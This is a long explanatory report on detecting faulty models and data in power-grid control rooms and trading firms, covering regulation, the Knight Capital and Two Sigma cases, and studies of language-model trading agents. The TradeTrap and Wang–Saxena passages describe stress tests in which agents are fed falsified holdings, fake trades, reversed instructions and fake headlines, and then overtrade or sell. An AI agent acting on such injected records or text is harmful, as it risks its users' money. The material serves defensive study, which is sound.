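NERC's operating standards require a real-time assessment at least once every 30 minutes. If the usual software breaks down, staff must still restore the tool, study the grid another way or get the assessment from another organisation. In 2003, MISO's estimator was off for about an hour and a half before anyone noticed, long enough to miss three such deadlines. A deadline would probably have exposed the problem sooner, provided someone checked that each assessment had run.

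Operators also need spare equipment. NERC's *Reliability Standard IRO-002-6* requires coordinators to run their monitoring systems, especially alarms and data transfers, over redundant infrastructure. The National Law Review describes a related NERC proposal, which FERC later approved, to require control centres to have separate routes for exchanging data and to test them at least every 90 days. A second route helps when a cable or server breaks, but not when a meter reads 5% too high, because both routes deliver the same wrong number.

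Enforcement depends heavily on records. Coordinators must keep evidence about data quality and the alarm monitor for the current and previous calendar years, but evidence about analysis quality for only 30 days. Auditors can ask for other evidence from further back. But some of ERCOT's pricing errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. If a model used in real-time assessments were slightly wrong for that long, most of the evidence might be gone by the time anyone looked.

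NERC counts having no alarm monitor as a "severe" violation. Having a monitor that gives no notification when the alarms fail is also a violation, rated "high", one level below.

### Voluntary guidance on AI

In November 2024 NERC published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. It offers guidance and is not an enforceable standard. According to the American Public Power Association, NERC's surveys and interviews found that the industry was already using such tools, though some organisations were trying to avoid them. The white paper therefore focuses on the questions a buyer or user should ask.

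NERC warns about cybersecurity and about using a model outside the domain it was trained for, such as relying on a solar forecaster to predict wind power, but most of its advice concerns people. Earlier control-room technologies often failed at first because their designers had paid too little attention to how operators would work with them. An AI tool that saves an operator some thinking may not help if it also adds distractions and makes the operator switch between tasks more often.

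NERC wants operators to be able to question the accuracy of a tool's answers, during operations and when developing new versions. To do this, they need something to compare the answers with. If the tool and the operators' screens use the same faulty meters, even an experienced operator may find the tool's answer reasonable.

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all, published more detailed advice. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers the use of AI in the computers that monitor and control physical equipment in power grids and other infrastructure. It is also voluntary.

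The agencies recommend validating a model in stages, first on test infrastructure, then on more realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then in production. Once the model is in service, engineers should log its inputs and outputs, keep checking its accuracy, and know its ratio of false alarms to true ones. Staff should also learn to check its output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or voltage reading. This last check is the most useful against a set of wrong readings that agree with one another, because it uses evidence from outside that set.

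CISA and its partners advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They expect such models to be used mainly on business networks, with data exported from the control system. The National Laboratory of the Rockies' demonstration assistant works much closer to the equipment, proposing changes to generators' output.

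The agencies recommend setting performance thresholds below which a plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. They also say engineers should plan how to bypass or replace the AI, and buyers should ask vendors for the ability to switch AI features off. But the guidance gives no figures for the thresholds. A threshold also works only if someone can measure the model's performance, which takes a month if the model predicts whether a generator will fail within a month.

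The guidance from CISA and its partners is weak on errors that grow unnoticed. Its monitoring example uses statistical process control to find outliers in a maintenance model's predictions, but a cumulative sum of the model's errors would catch slow drift better. The guidance also recommends continuously updating models with new operating data, which can hide a sensor's drift.

The guidance also includes a fictional assessment of a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk the assessment lists is that the owner might replace equipment too early. The model could also report a failing generator as healthy, which is more dangerous and harder to notice because no alarm or recommendation appears.

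### The EU's AI Act

The European Union has binding rules for AI in critical infrastructure, but the main ones don't apply yet. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, classifies AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water, or in managing road traffic.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only improves efficiency or convenience doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

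A model that warns operators of dangerously overloaded lines clearly has a safety purpose. A demand forecaster is harder to classify, because its supplier can describe it as a tool for efficient scheduling, but a large error on a very cold evening might contribute to a blackout. Suppliers determine a system's intended purpose, so disputes will probably be about whether its failure would endanger anyone.

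High-risk systems must automatically log events throughout their lifetime, and both the supplier and the operator must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The supplier must make the system resilient to errors and faults and state its accuracy in the instructions. If the system keeps learning in service, the supplier must reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation. The supplier must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, and report serious and irreversible disruptions of critical infrastructure within two days of learning of them.

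Of these rules, the monitoring duty comes closest to requiring a check for drift. But it sets no minimum accuracy and no maximum detection delay, so a supplier could comply with a test that takes months to detect a slowly growing error. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plans.

| AI system | Date from which the high-risk rules apply |
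|---|---|
| Safety component in electricity supply or road traffic | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by EU product-safety law | 2 August 2028 |
| Older system intended for use by public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older system | Only after a significant change in its design |

The first of these dates was originally 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. An "older" system is one that was already on the market or in service when the rules for its category began to apply. A private grid company could therefore install a model in November 2027 and run it for years without meeting the new requirements. How long it could do so will depend largely on whether regulators treat retraining as a significant change of design.

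While the EU's AI rules for critical infrastructure are postponed, European grid operators must still follow the rules on cybersecurity and infrastructure resilience, as well as energy law and technical safety requirements, according to Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*.

The road-traffic category covers systems that manage traffic, such as software that controls signals. Self-driving cars mostly come under the EU's separate vehicle-approval laws.

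### Which errors would the rules catch?

NERC's standards cover the failures of 2003 well but the likely failures of AI much less well. The judgements in the table are for a North American control room that does only what the binding rules require.

| Error | Relevant requirement | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm software stops | Alarm process monitor | Caught, unless the monitor fails too or checks only that the program is running |
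| One meter is badly wrong | Procedure for data quality | Usually caught by a range check or a bad-data test |
| Several meters are wrong in a consistent way | Procedure for data quality | Probably missed, because the readings are current, plausible and in agreement |
| A learned model used in real-time assessments drifts | Procedure for the quality of analysis | Depends on the criteria the operator chose |
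| A learned demand forecaster drifts | None of the requirements above | Depends on whether staff compare forecasts with actual demand |

For demand forecasts, the last two rows are less worrying than they look. Operators soon learn the true demand, and they have a strong incentive to compare it with the forecast because bad forecasts cost money. The incentive is weaker for a model that screens for rare dangers, such as CAISO's tool that reviews outage requests. A missed conflict between two outages may have no consequences for years, so the model can get worse while its record still looks perfect.

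### Relays and manual operation as a last defence

Some errors will get past all these checks, but wrong information in the control room doesn't disable the grid's physical protection. A conventional protective relay measures the current and voltage at its own location and opens a circuit breaker when they indicate a fault, without using the state estimate. When FirstEnergy's lines touched trees in 2003, relays disconnected them even though the operators' alarms had failed. Relays can also limit the damage from a bad command, whether it came from a person or a program, because they disconnect equipment when conditions become dangerous.

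Relays mainly protect equipment, though, and they do it by cutting connections. When a line disconnects, its power moves to other lines, which may then disconnect too. The line that FirstEnergy lost at 16:06 had no short circuit. Its relay disconnected it because the heavy load and low voltage produced measurements like those of a distant fault. The blackout spread rapidly from there.

A relay also acts on stored settings, and a wrong setting can go unnoticed until conditions change. The blackout of November 1965, which affected about 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario, began when a relay disconnected a healthy line near Niagara Falls. The relay was set too low for the power the line had come to carry. It had no broken parts, so an inspection for faulty parts would not have found the problem.

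Manual operation is the other fallback. Operators can telephone power stations, send crews to substations and order cuts in demand. This works for problems that develop over many minutes, but not for a sudden fall in frequency. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Regular drills without the AI tools would help preserve those skills.

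Drills don't solve the problem of knowing when to take over. FirstEnergy's operators could have telephoned at any time that afternoon to order cuts in demand, but they saw no reason to because their screens showed no alarms.

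## How do trading systems come to act on false records or altered settings?

A trading system works in a loop. It uses market data, such as prices and news, to make a forecast. It then calculates from the forecast how many shares it should hold, checks its ledger for how many it already has, and sends an order for the difference. The exchange or broker reports each completed trade, which traders call a fill. The system adds the fill to its ledger and starts again.

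The order comes from a subtraction:

order = target holding − recorded holding

An error in either the target or the recorded holding produces a wrong order, but the consequences can differ greatly. Suppose the system should hold 1,000 shares. If bad data or a bad forecast raises the target to 1,200, the system buys 1,200 and stops, leaving it with 200 too many. It also ends up with 200 too many if the ledger starts out 200 shares too low but still records new fills. But if the ledger stops recording fills, the recorded holding never reaches the target, and the system buys another 1,000 shares in every cycle until its money runs out or someone intervenes.

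In October 2011, Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its desks used test data to generate automatic price quotes, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, the SEC. The firm had used the data to test its disaster recovery over a weekend, and the desk was still using it on Monday morning. Knight responded by addressing that particular accident, for example by adding the test data to a checklist, but it still had no way of testing whether its systems were relying on stale data. Ten months later, a fault in a different part of the loop cost the firm about 60 times as much.

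### Altered parameters at Two Sigma

Errors in the forecast can last much longer, as at Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that manages more than $60 billion. In a January 2025 order, the SEC found that many employees could edit the database that held the parameters of some of the firm's machine-learned models. Staff raised concerns about this in 2019. Starting in November 2021, one modeller changed 14 models that the firm was already using to trade, and nobody detected the changes until the firm began monitoring for them in August 2023. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, according to Mint's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Tweaked Models to Boost His Pay, US Says*.

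The changes involved a setting called a decorrelation parameter. A firm that combines many forecasts gains little from two that always agree, so it may remove the part of a new model's forecast that its existing models already supply. The parameter controls how much to remove.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. The existing models' forecast for a share is E. The new model's raw forecast is 0.8E + 0.6U, where U is information the existing models lack. E and U are unrelated and vary by the same amount. With a decorrelation parameter d, the forecast becomes:

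new forecast = 0.8 × (1 − d) × E + 0.6 × U

| Decorrelation parameter d | New forecast | Correlation with E | Total weight on E after adding the two forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6U | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4E + 0.6U | 0.55 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 0.8E + 0.6U | 0.80 | 1.8 |

When d is 1, the new model contributes only new information, but when d is 0, the firm bets 80% more on its old forecast while its managers think they have added a new one. A range check wouldn't catch the change, because both 0 and 1 are legitimate settings. The copied part also makes the new model look good, because a model that largely repeats E will predict prices well if E does.

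The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges much the same pattern. According to the SEC, the modeller, Jian Wu, changed the 14 models so that they effectively replicated the forecasts of other Two Sigma models, then presented them as sources of unique forecasts. Stempel, reporting for Reuters, adds that the firm allegedly began to rely on Wu's models more because it believed they were different enough.

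Some funds gained over $400 million from the changes, and others lost about $165 million, which Two Sigma repaid. Before that repayment, clients as a whole were more than $235 million ahead, so an alarm triggered by falling total profits would not have gone off. Even the clients who gained had taken risks they hadn't agreed to, because the firm was trading in amounts and concentrations that differed from its intended strategies.

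Employees began to uncover the scheme in 2023, Stempel reports, when they noticed that Wu's models were more closely correlated with other models than they expected. The firm could have looked for this much earlier, because checking whether two models make the same forecast doesn't require waiting for the outcome, as testing their accuracy does. If the models each cover thousands of shares, one day's forecasts may be enough to reveal that a correlation has risen from 0 to 0.8. Two Sigma required new models to be original, but it apparently didn't keep checking this after release, and the changes went undetected for about 21 months.

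Wu gave a different account in a December 2023 court petition, which said that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval and blamed the losses on the firm's "abysmally weak controls". eFinancialCareers' *How to earn $23m aged 33 as a quant in a hedge fund* (2023) reports that, according to the petition, Wu had designed the models for six long-short portfolios, which buy some shares and bet against others. The petition attributed the losses to the firm's decision to use the models in other portfolios too, including some that mainly bought shares. A model can be wrong for a portfolio even when nobody has altered its parameters.

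Wu's petition acknowledges parameter changes in 2021 and 2023, and the SEC found the firm's controls inadequate. The two sides still disagree about whether Wu had permission to make the changes and whether the changes caused the losses.

On 11 September 2025, federal prosecutors announced charges of wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering against Wu, and the SEC filed its civil suit. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* that Wu made the changes to increase a pay package that reached about $23 million. Wu also allegedly tested the models on data that misrepresented how they would perform and, after the firm discovered the scheme, altered the parameters again to hide the earlier changes. Such an edit destroys the evidence of earlier changes if the database keeps only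 current values. Prosecutors described Wu as a fugitive, and no public report of an arrest, trial or judgment had appeared by early December 2026.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight's large loss on 1 August 2012 came from a fault in SMARS, the software that sent the firm's orders to exchanges, and involved no AI. SMARS split each customer's order, called the parent order, into smaller "child" orders.

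Power Peg, an old function in SMARS, originally counted the shares bought or sold for each parent order and stopped sending child orders when the parent was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would keep sending child orders indefinitely if it was switched back on.

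In July 2012, Knight was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. Knight's new code reused the flag (a stored yes-or-no setting) that had once switched on Power Peg. The firm intended to delete the old Power Peg code at the same time, but the technician who installed the update missed one of the eight servers, and no rule required a second person to check. Setting the flag to "yes" now switched on the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Checking the flag alone would not have revealed the fault, because its value was correct.

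When the market opened, the eighth server began sending child orders with no stopping point. Another part of Knight's software registered that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS. As with the stuck ledger at the start of this section, the recorded quantity never reached the target.

Over about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted purchases. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of shares, which it didn't own and would have to buy later. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's case, according to NYU Law.

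Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Nor did staff use them to diagnose the problem after the market opened.

A second, larger and more obvious warning came from the account that held trades Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer's order, which senior staff saw filling up at the open. Much like the residuals in earlier sections, the account contained the difference between what Knight had traded and what its customers had ordered. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account, but no software enforced it. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so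 staff couldn't quickly work out where the new ones were coming from.

The fault was therefore silent only until 9:30. After that, people at Knight knew something was badly wrong but couldn't identify it, and they tried to repair the system while it was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The older software contained the fault, so the flagged orders then started Power Peg on those servers as well. Undoing the latest change is often sensible, as when Airbus returned its A320s to older software, though it failed here.

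### Agents with false ledgers

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether trading agents built on language models would handle false records any better than Knight's router, which used fixed rules. It used backtests, which replay past prices to see how a strategy would have performed. Each agent started with $5,000 and traded roughly 100 stocks from the NASDAQ-100 index during October, with no trading costs.

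The researchers, at Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested two designs. In an "adaptive" agent, the language model chooses which tools to use and when. A "procedural" agent always follows the same stages of analysis, decision and order placement. In one set of tests, the researchers falsified the holdings that the agent read from its records but kept the true trades in a separate log, so they could measure how far the agent's records had diverged from the truth.

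The simplest of these tests always set the adaptive agent's reported holding of a certain stock to zero. Suppose, for example, that an agent with $5,000 has a target of putting a fifth of its money into a stock that costs $100 a share, which comes to 10 shares.

| Cycle | Recorded holding | Order | True holding afterwards | Cash afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Buy 10 | 10 | $4,000 |
| 2 | 0 | Buy 10 | 20 | $3,000 |
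| 3 | 0 | Buy 10 | 30 | $2,000 |
| 4 | 0 | Buy 10 | 40 | $1,000 |
| 5 | 0 | Buy 10 | 50 | $0 |

Each order is reasonable given the recorded holding, but after five cycles the agent has put all its money into one stock, and it stops buying only because it has run out of cash.

After the first cycle, the records show $4,000 in cash and no shares, so $1,000 is missing. Adding up the agent's assets would reveal the error immediately, provided the cash figure was right. Firms usually also check the ledger against the broker's records, a step called reconciliation that the next section covers.

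Yan and colleagues falsified other records and settings as well. The results were:

| What the researchers changed | Agent | Return without the change | Return with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding in one stock always reported as zero | Adaptive | 7.81% | 9.83% |
| Holding always reported as positive | Procedural | 0.91% | −61.02% |
| False trades added to saved records | Adaptive | 7.81% | 1.88% |
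| False trades added to saved records | Procedural | 0.99% | −0.17% |
| Key instructions reversed | Adaptive | 7.81% | 0.89% |
| Key instructions reversed | Procedural | 0.91% | 0.57% |

The agent whose records were missing a holding made more money than it did with accurate records, because it kept buying a stock in a rising market. But it also took much more risk. Its largest holding averaged 44% of the portfolio, up from 26%, and peaked at 63%. The volatility of its returns rose by almost half. As at Two Sigma, anyone who looked only at profit would have seen an improvement.

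The procedural agent's records, by contrast, always showed a holding, so it kept selling. Because the test allowed short selling, it could sell shares it didn't have. Cash doesn't limit this loop, since every sale brings in more. Suppose the agent in the earlier example sells 10 shares at $100 in each of 30 cycles. It then has $35,000 in cash but owes 300 shares. If the price rises by 10%, buying them back costs $33,000, which leaves $2,000 of the original $5,000, a loss of 60%.

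The actual result was similar. The procedural agent's positions averaged almost six and a half times its capital, and it lost 61% while its reported cash balance went up. Its Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of performance, also looked healthy at 1.98. The ratio divides the average return, after subtracting the return on a safe investment, by the volatility, and investors generally consider anything near 2 very good. The agent probably scored well because percentage returns can have a positive average even when an investor is losing money. A 100% gain followed by a 60% loss averages a 20% gain but turns $100 into $80.

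### Slow losses and false memories

The false trades did less obvious damage, so they might be harder to find. After some trading sessions, the researchers added invented entries to the file where the agent stored its positions. The entries showed the agent selling its holdings and buying other stocks, with realistic times, prices and identification numbers. The agent then planned its next trades based on a portfolio it didn't have.

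The adaptive agent lost about three-quarters of its return but never crashed. Its largest drop from a peak grew from 2.33% to 3.41%, but its volatility fell from 13.70% to 10.94%, so a monitor set to detect wild swings would have shown a calmer portfolio.

An agent can also act on a false account of its holdings when nobody has tampered with its records. In another test, Yan and colleagues fed an adaptive agent false prices. On 22 October the data showed Apple at $100 and Microsoft at $200, both down by about 60%, and the agent spent 78% of its cash on the two stocks. The next day the false prices recovered and it sold everything. On 24 October it did nothing, because it reasoned as though it still held nine Apple shares. The record of the sale was correct, but accurate records don't prevent this kind of error if the language model fails to consult them or misreads them.

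Written instructions can also contain errors. They do much the same job for a language-model agent as settings do in ordinary software, and changing a few words can reverse a strategy. When the researchers reversed key instructions about which signals to favour, the adaptive agent made 391 trades instead of 47 and at one point had almost all its money in one stock. The procedural agent barely changed its behaviour, perhaps because its fixed stages left the model fewer choices. However, those stages did not protect it when its record of its holdings was wrong.

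### What one month of old prices leaves out

The direction of the market largely determined which of the two holding errors looked worse. In a falling month, the agent that kept buying would have lost money and the one that kept selling would have profited. The first agent's gain of about two percentage points is therefore weak evidence about the error itself.

It is also unclear how much luck was involved. The procedural agent's returns were similar in two unaltered runs (0.91% and 0.99%), but its volatility was 9.29% in the first and 5.70% in the second. Differences of a few points between single runs could easily be chance. A 61% loss is too large to dismiss as chance, and the true trading log shows how it happened.

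Real trading would also change the size of the losses. The agent that made 391 trades paid no trading costs, whereas a real one would have paid at least the gap between the buying and selling price each time. But a real broker would demand collateral for short sales and would probably have closed the procedural agent's position long before it reached six times the account's value. A $5,000 account is also too small to move the price of a large company's shares, while Knight's orders were big enough to do so. In 37 stocks, they made up more than half of all trading during the incident, and the price moved by more than 10%.

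The researchers introduced the errors themselves, so the results show what an agent may do with a false ledger, but not how often ledgers go wrong in real use. The results also don't show how long an error would last before a person noticed it, because nobody in a backtest receives an account statement that might reveal it.

### What published designs leave out

Small investors are already using agents like these. By September 2026, more than 150,000 Robinhood brokerage accounts had AI agents, according to a company figure cited in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). Wang and Saxena also point out that builders tend to copy a few published designs. Their review, from the same month, examined 15 of those designs and the code released for seven of them.

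None of the 15 papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model to respond. None of the seven code releases has code outside the model that limits position size or sells automatically after a certain loss. A limit that the model applies itself can fail when the ledger is wrong. Suppose the agent in the table of repeated purchases had been instructed never to put more than 30% of its money into one stock. Before each of the five purchases, it would see a recorded holding of zero, calculate that another 10 shares came to only 20%, and place the order. The limit would help only if it were checked against a record that the error hadn't reached, such as the broker's.

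The designs do little to check incoming information either. No paper has its agent both check where a report came from and look for a second source before acting on it. Wang and Saxena gave three language models a fake headline about a stock they held, and all three sold their entire position. The models also fell for a fake press release from a real hoax in 2000, which had cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. Human traders had fallen for it too, so the weakness isn't unique to AI. Wang and Saxena also simulated hundreds of agents reacting in the same way, a danger that a later section covers.

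Agents in service may have limits that the seven releases lack. None of the releases contains the code needed to place real orders, so whoever connects one to a brokerage account has to write that code and could add limits at the same time. But a builder who relies on the paper may not realise how much is missing. Four of the releases lack a component that their paper or documentation describes, and in one of these, QuantAgent, the missing component is the agent meant to manage risk.

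The review's detailed scores are less dependable than these findings. Wang and Saxena rated each design for robustness and security. A language model they asked to make the same judgements disagreed with them on 53% of the ratings, and their ratings of the papers matched those of the released code in only 39 of 63 cases. Whether a program contains a position limit is much simpler to judge, and anyone can check by reading the code.

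## Which controls catch a faulty trading model, and how soon?

A firm can check each order before sending it, watch its trading live, and compare records afterwards. The check before sending takes a fraction of a second and can prevent a loss altogether, but it uses little more than the order's price, its size and a running total. Better evidence, such as the broker's records or the day's profit, is available only after the trades.

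### Before the order

In the United States, the main requirement is the SEC's Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011). A broker with direct access to an exchange must reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. It must also reject orders that look like duplicates or whose price or size is outside set bounds. The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

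The EU's equivalent is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, which Britain kept after leaving the EU. Before releasing a trading algorithm, a firm must limit the algorithm's positions, the number of securities it trades, the number of exchanges it uses, and the price, value and number of its orders. The FIX Trading Community's *ValueCheckTypeCodeSet*, a list of standard codes for trading messages, has separate codes for two of the EU's checks, price collars and maximum order values.

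A price collar compares an order's price with a reference, such as the last trade. If a share last traded at $50 and the collar is 5%, the software blocks a purchase at $53. It accepts one at $51, even if a faulty forecast has made the model buy a share it should be selling.

Limits on single orders don't stop a faulty program that sends many small ones. Suppose a firm allows at most 10,000 shares per order, and a faulty program sends 100 orders a second, each for 100 shares at $50. Every order passes, and the firm's purchases grow by $500,000 a second. A $20 million limit on total purchases would stop the program after 40 seconds. Knight Capital's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so software that enforced the firm's own $2 million limit could have stopped the orders almost immediately. Rule 15c3-5 was already in force, and the SEC charged Knight with breaking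 it.

The overall limit works only if it covers every order. According to *Market Access Rule*, by FINRA, which supervises US brokers, some firms use several separate control systems and never consider the total across them. A customer with a $20 million limit on each of four routes to the market could then buy $80 million of shares. Other firms exclude certain types of order from the checks, or set thresholds without considering how much trading in a share the market can absorb.

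Rule 15c3-5 requires the broker to have direct and exclusive control of the financial limits, so a false ledger in a customer's AI agent needn't affect them. But a credit limit only stops customers from trading beyond their means. It wouldn't stop an agent that keeps buying one stock until it has spent a whole $5,000 account.

### While the system is trading

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), as reproduced by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, also requires European firms to monitor all their algorithmic trading in real time for signs of disorder. Exchanges must monitor trading too, and the rules for them, published on the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, require alerts to appear within five seconds. A person then needs more time to understand the alert.

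If the person decides to stop, they can use the kill switch that RTS 6 requires, which can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders. Cancelling orders doesn't undo completed trades. It also doesn't prevent a faulty program from sending new orders, so the firm must be able to switch the algorithm off too. The firm has to know which algorithm sent each order, which Knight's staff couldn't work out.

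Stopping a trading program is also risky. A program might buy shares and sell futures (contracts to trade at a set price later) so that gains on one offset losses on the other. If someone stops it between the two steps, the firm is left with half of the trade and can lose money, even if the fault was in another program.

### When the checks stopped too many traders

Some trading firms use a data-integrity pause, in which the firm's own software halts its trading when incoming prices look wrong. This keeps the firm from trading on false prices if a data feed breaks. The software might compare each price with the last few, or with the same price from a second feed.

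On 6 May 2010, many firms' systems paused at about the same time, and the prices were real. The staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, described this "flash crash" in a joint report that September. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Volume rose as fast automated traders passed the contracts back and forth, so the algorithm sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes. The company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts with algorithms that considered price and time.

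At 2:45:28, a safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and their price soon began to recover. Individual shares kept falling. Market makers, the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, had systems that paused automatically after large price moves. Their staff then had to judge whether the data were false, how much risk the firm was carrying, and whether exchanges would later cancel its trades. Some firms resumed trading but offered worse prices, and others withdrew completely.

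With so few buyers left, some sell orders matched placeholder bids that nobody had expected to use, and some shares sold for a cent. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were made at prices more than 60% away from those a few minutes earlier. The exchanges cancelled these trades.

A data-integrity check can't distinguish a false price from a true but extreme one. Pausing is reasonable for a single firm in either case, but when many firms pause, they withdraw liquidity, the supply of willing buyers and sellers, just when the market needs it. The futures exchange's pause did less harm because it stopped both buying and selling, while the market makers' pauses removed buyers as sell orders kept arriving.

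US regulators later introduced price bands for individual shares. For most of the day, a large company's shares must trade within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, exchanges pause trading in the share for five minutes. They also halt the whole market if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, with further thresholds at 13% and 20%.

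The band for single shares is set around a share's average price over the last five minutes, so it has the weakness described in the section on slow errors. A share that falls by 1% a minute loses about 45% in an hour but never reaches the edge of the band, because it stays only about 2.5% below that average. The market-wide halt uses a baseline that is fixed for the day. Neither control reacts to a faulty model unless the model's trades move prices a long way, so neither will catch one that loses a little on each of many small orders.

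### After the trade

Reconciliation compares the firm's ledger with an outside record of its trades, usually from the broker or the clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers and guarantees their trades. If the ledger shows 12,000 shares and the broker's record shows 13,000, a purchase of 1,000 is probably missing from the ledger. RTS 6 calls for post-trade reconciliation, and Rule 15c3-5 requires immediate reports of completed trades to a broker's surveillance staff.

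The damage depends on how often the firm reconciles its records. Suppose a ledger has stopped recording purchases, so the system buys another 1,000 shares every minute. A check at the close of a 390-minute US trading day would find nearly 390,000 unwanted shares, while a check every five minutes would find at most about 5,000.

Frequent checks cause more false alarms because the firm's records and its brokers' records rarely update at the same instant. Firms therefore wait a little or ignore small differences, and ignoring them can let a small, lasting error go unnoticed. A perfect match also proves only that the firm made the trades it recorded. Two Sigma's ledger could have matched its brokers' records every day while its models were using altered parameters to select trades.

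Profit attribution can reveal such errors. Analysts divide the day's profit into parts with known causes, such as movements of the whole market, the model's forecasts and trading costs, then examine the unexplained remainder. This residual is like the gap between a meter's reading and the grid estimate.

For example, suppose a stored setting puts the cost of trading at 0.02% of each trade's value, when the true cost is 0.03%. A desk that trades $100 million a day earns $10,000 a day less than its model predicts, or about $2.5 million a year. No order looks unusual and the ledger is correct. The time needed to notice depends on the comparison:

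| What the firm examines | Typical daily noise | Trading days until the shortfall stands out |
|---|---|---|
| Total profit | $200,000 | 1,600 |
| Unexplained profit after attribution | $20,000 | 16 |
| Stored cost against the broker's invoice | Almost none | 1 |

The shortfall "stands out" when its average is twice its standard error, assuming each day's noise is independent. Detecting the mistake from total profit alone would take more than six years. Attributing profit to its sources cuts the noise to a tenth and the delay to a hundredth, because the number of days needed rises with the square of the noise. Checking the cost setting against the invoice is faster still, but someone has to suspect that setting or routinely check every setting.

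Attributing a model's gains also depends on which causes the analysts list. If a new model has learned to reproduce an old one's forecasts without anyone noticing, its gains will look like its own forecasting skill unless the analysts list the old forecasts as a separate cause.

### What bank regulators ask for

Validation and audit examine the model itself. In the United States, the main guidance for banks is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which the Federal Reserve issued on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. It replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. It applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so it doesn't cover hedge funds such as Two Sigma.

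Under SR 26-2, a bank generally validates a model before first using it. If an urgent business need requires using the model sooner, the bank should consider restricting it or monitoring it more closely in the meantime. Validation mainly involves experts examining the model's design, assumptions and data, and comparing its outputs with what actually happened. After release, the bank monitors whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or markets change. Under the guidance, a model's critics should have enough independence and standing to get it changed, and banks should consider models together in case they share data or assumptions.

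These ideas suit slow errors well, but SR 26-2 sets no deadline for finding one. How often a bank monitors a model depends on the model's importance and the available data. According to the consultancy Patomak's summary, *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the agencies dropped the expectation of an annual review, much of the detailed advice on monitoring, and explicit roles for a bank's board. The guidance also isn't enforceable. Regulators won't criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

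The definition of a model leaves gaps too. It covers methods based on statistical, economic or financial theory but excludes software that only follows fixed rules, so it includes a price forecast learned from data but probably not an order router like Knight's. A footnote also excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which acts with some independence, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks have to decide for themselves how to control these systems.

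The American Bankers Association supports this exclusion. Its president, Rob Nichols, argued in ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026) that the old guidance predated generative AI, and that uncertainty about how it applied had held back innovation. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* agrees that the old framework didn't fit language models but objects that the agencies removed it without replacing it. It adds that in a chain of agents, each one's output becomes the next one's input, so a mistake can spread through the whole process. According to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026), state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies.

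Both sides accept that the old tests were a poor fit, but they disagree about what banks should do until new ones exist. The critics have the better case where agents can trade or move money. A bank's general duty to manage risk still applies, but it doesn't specify which errors to test for.

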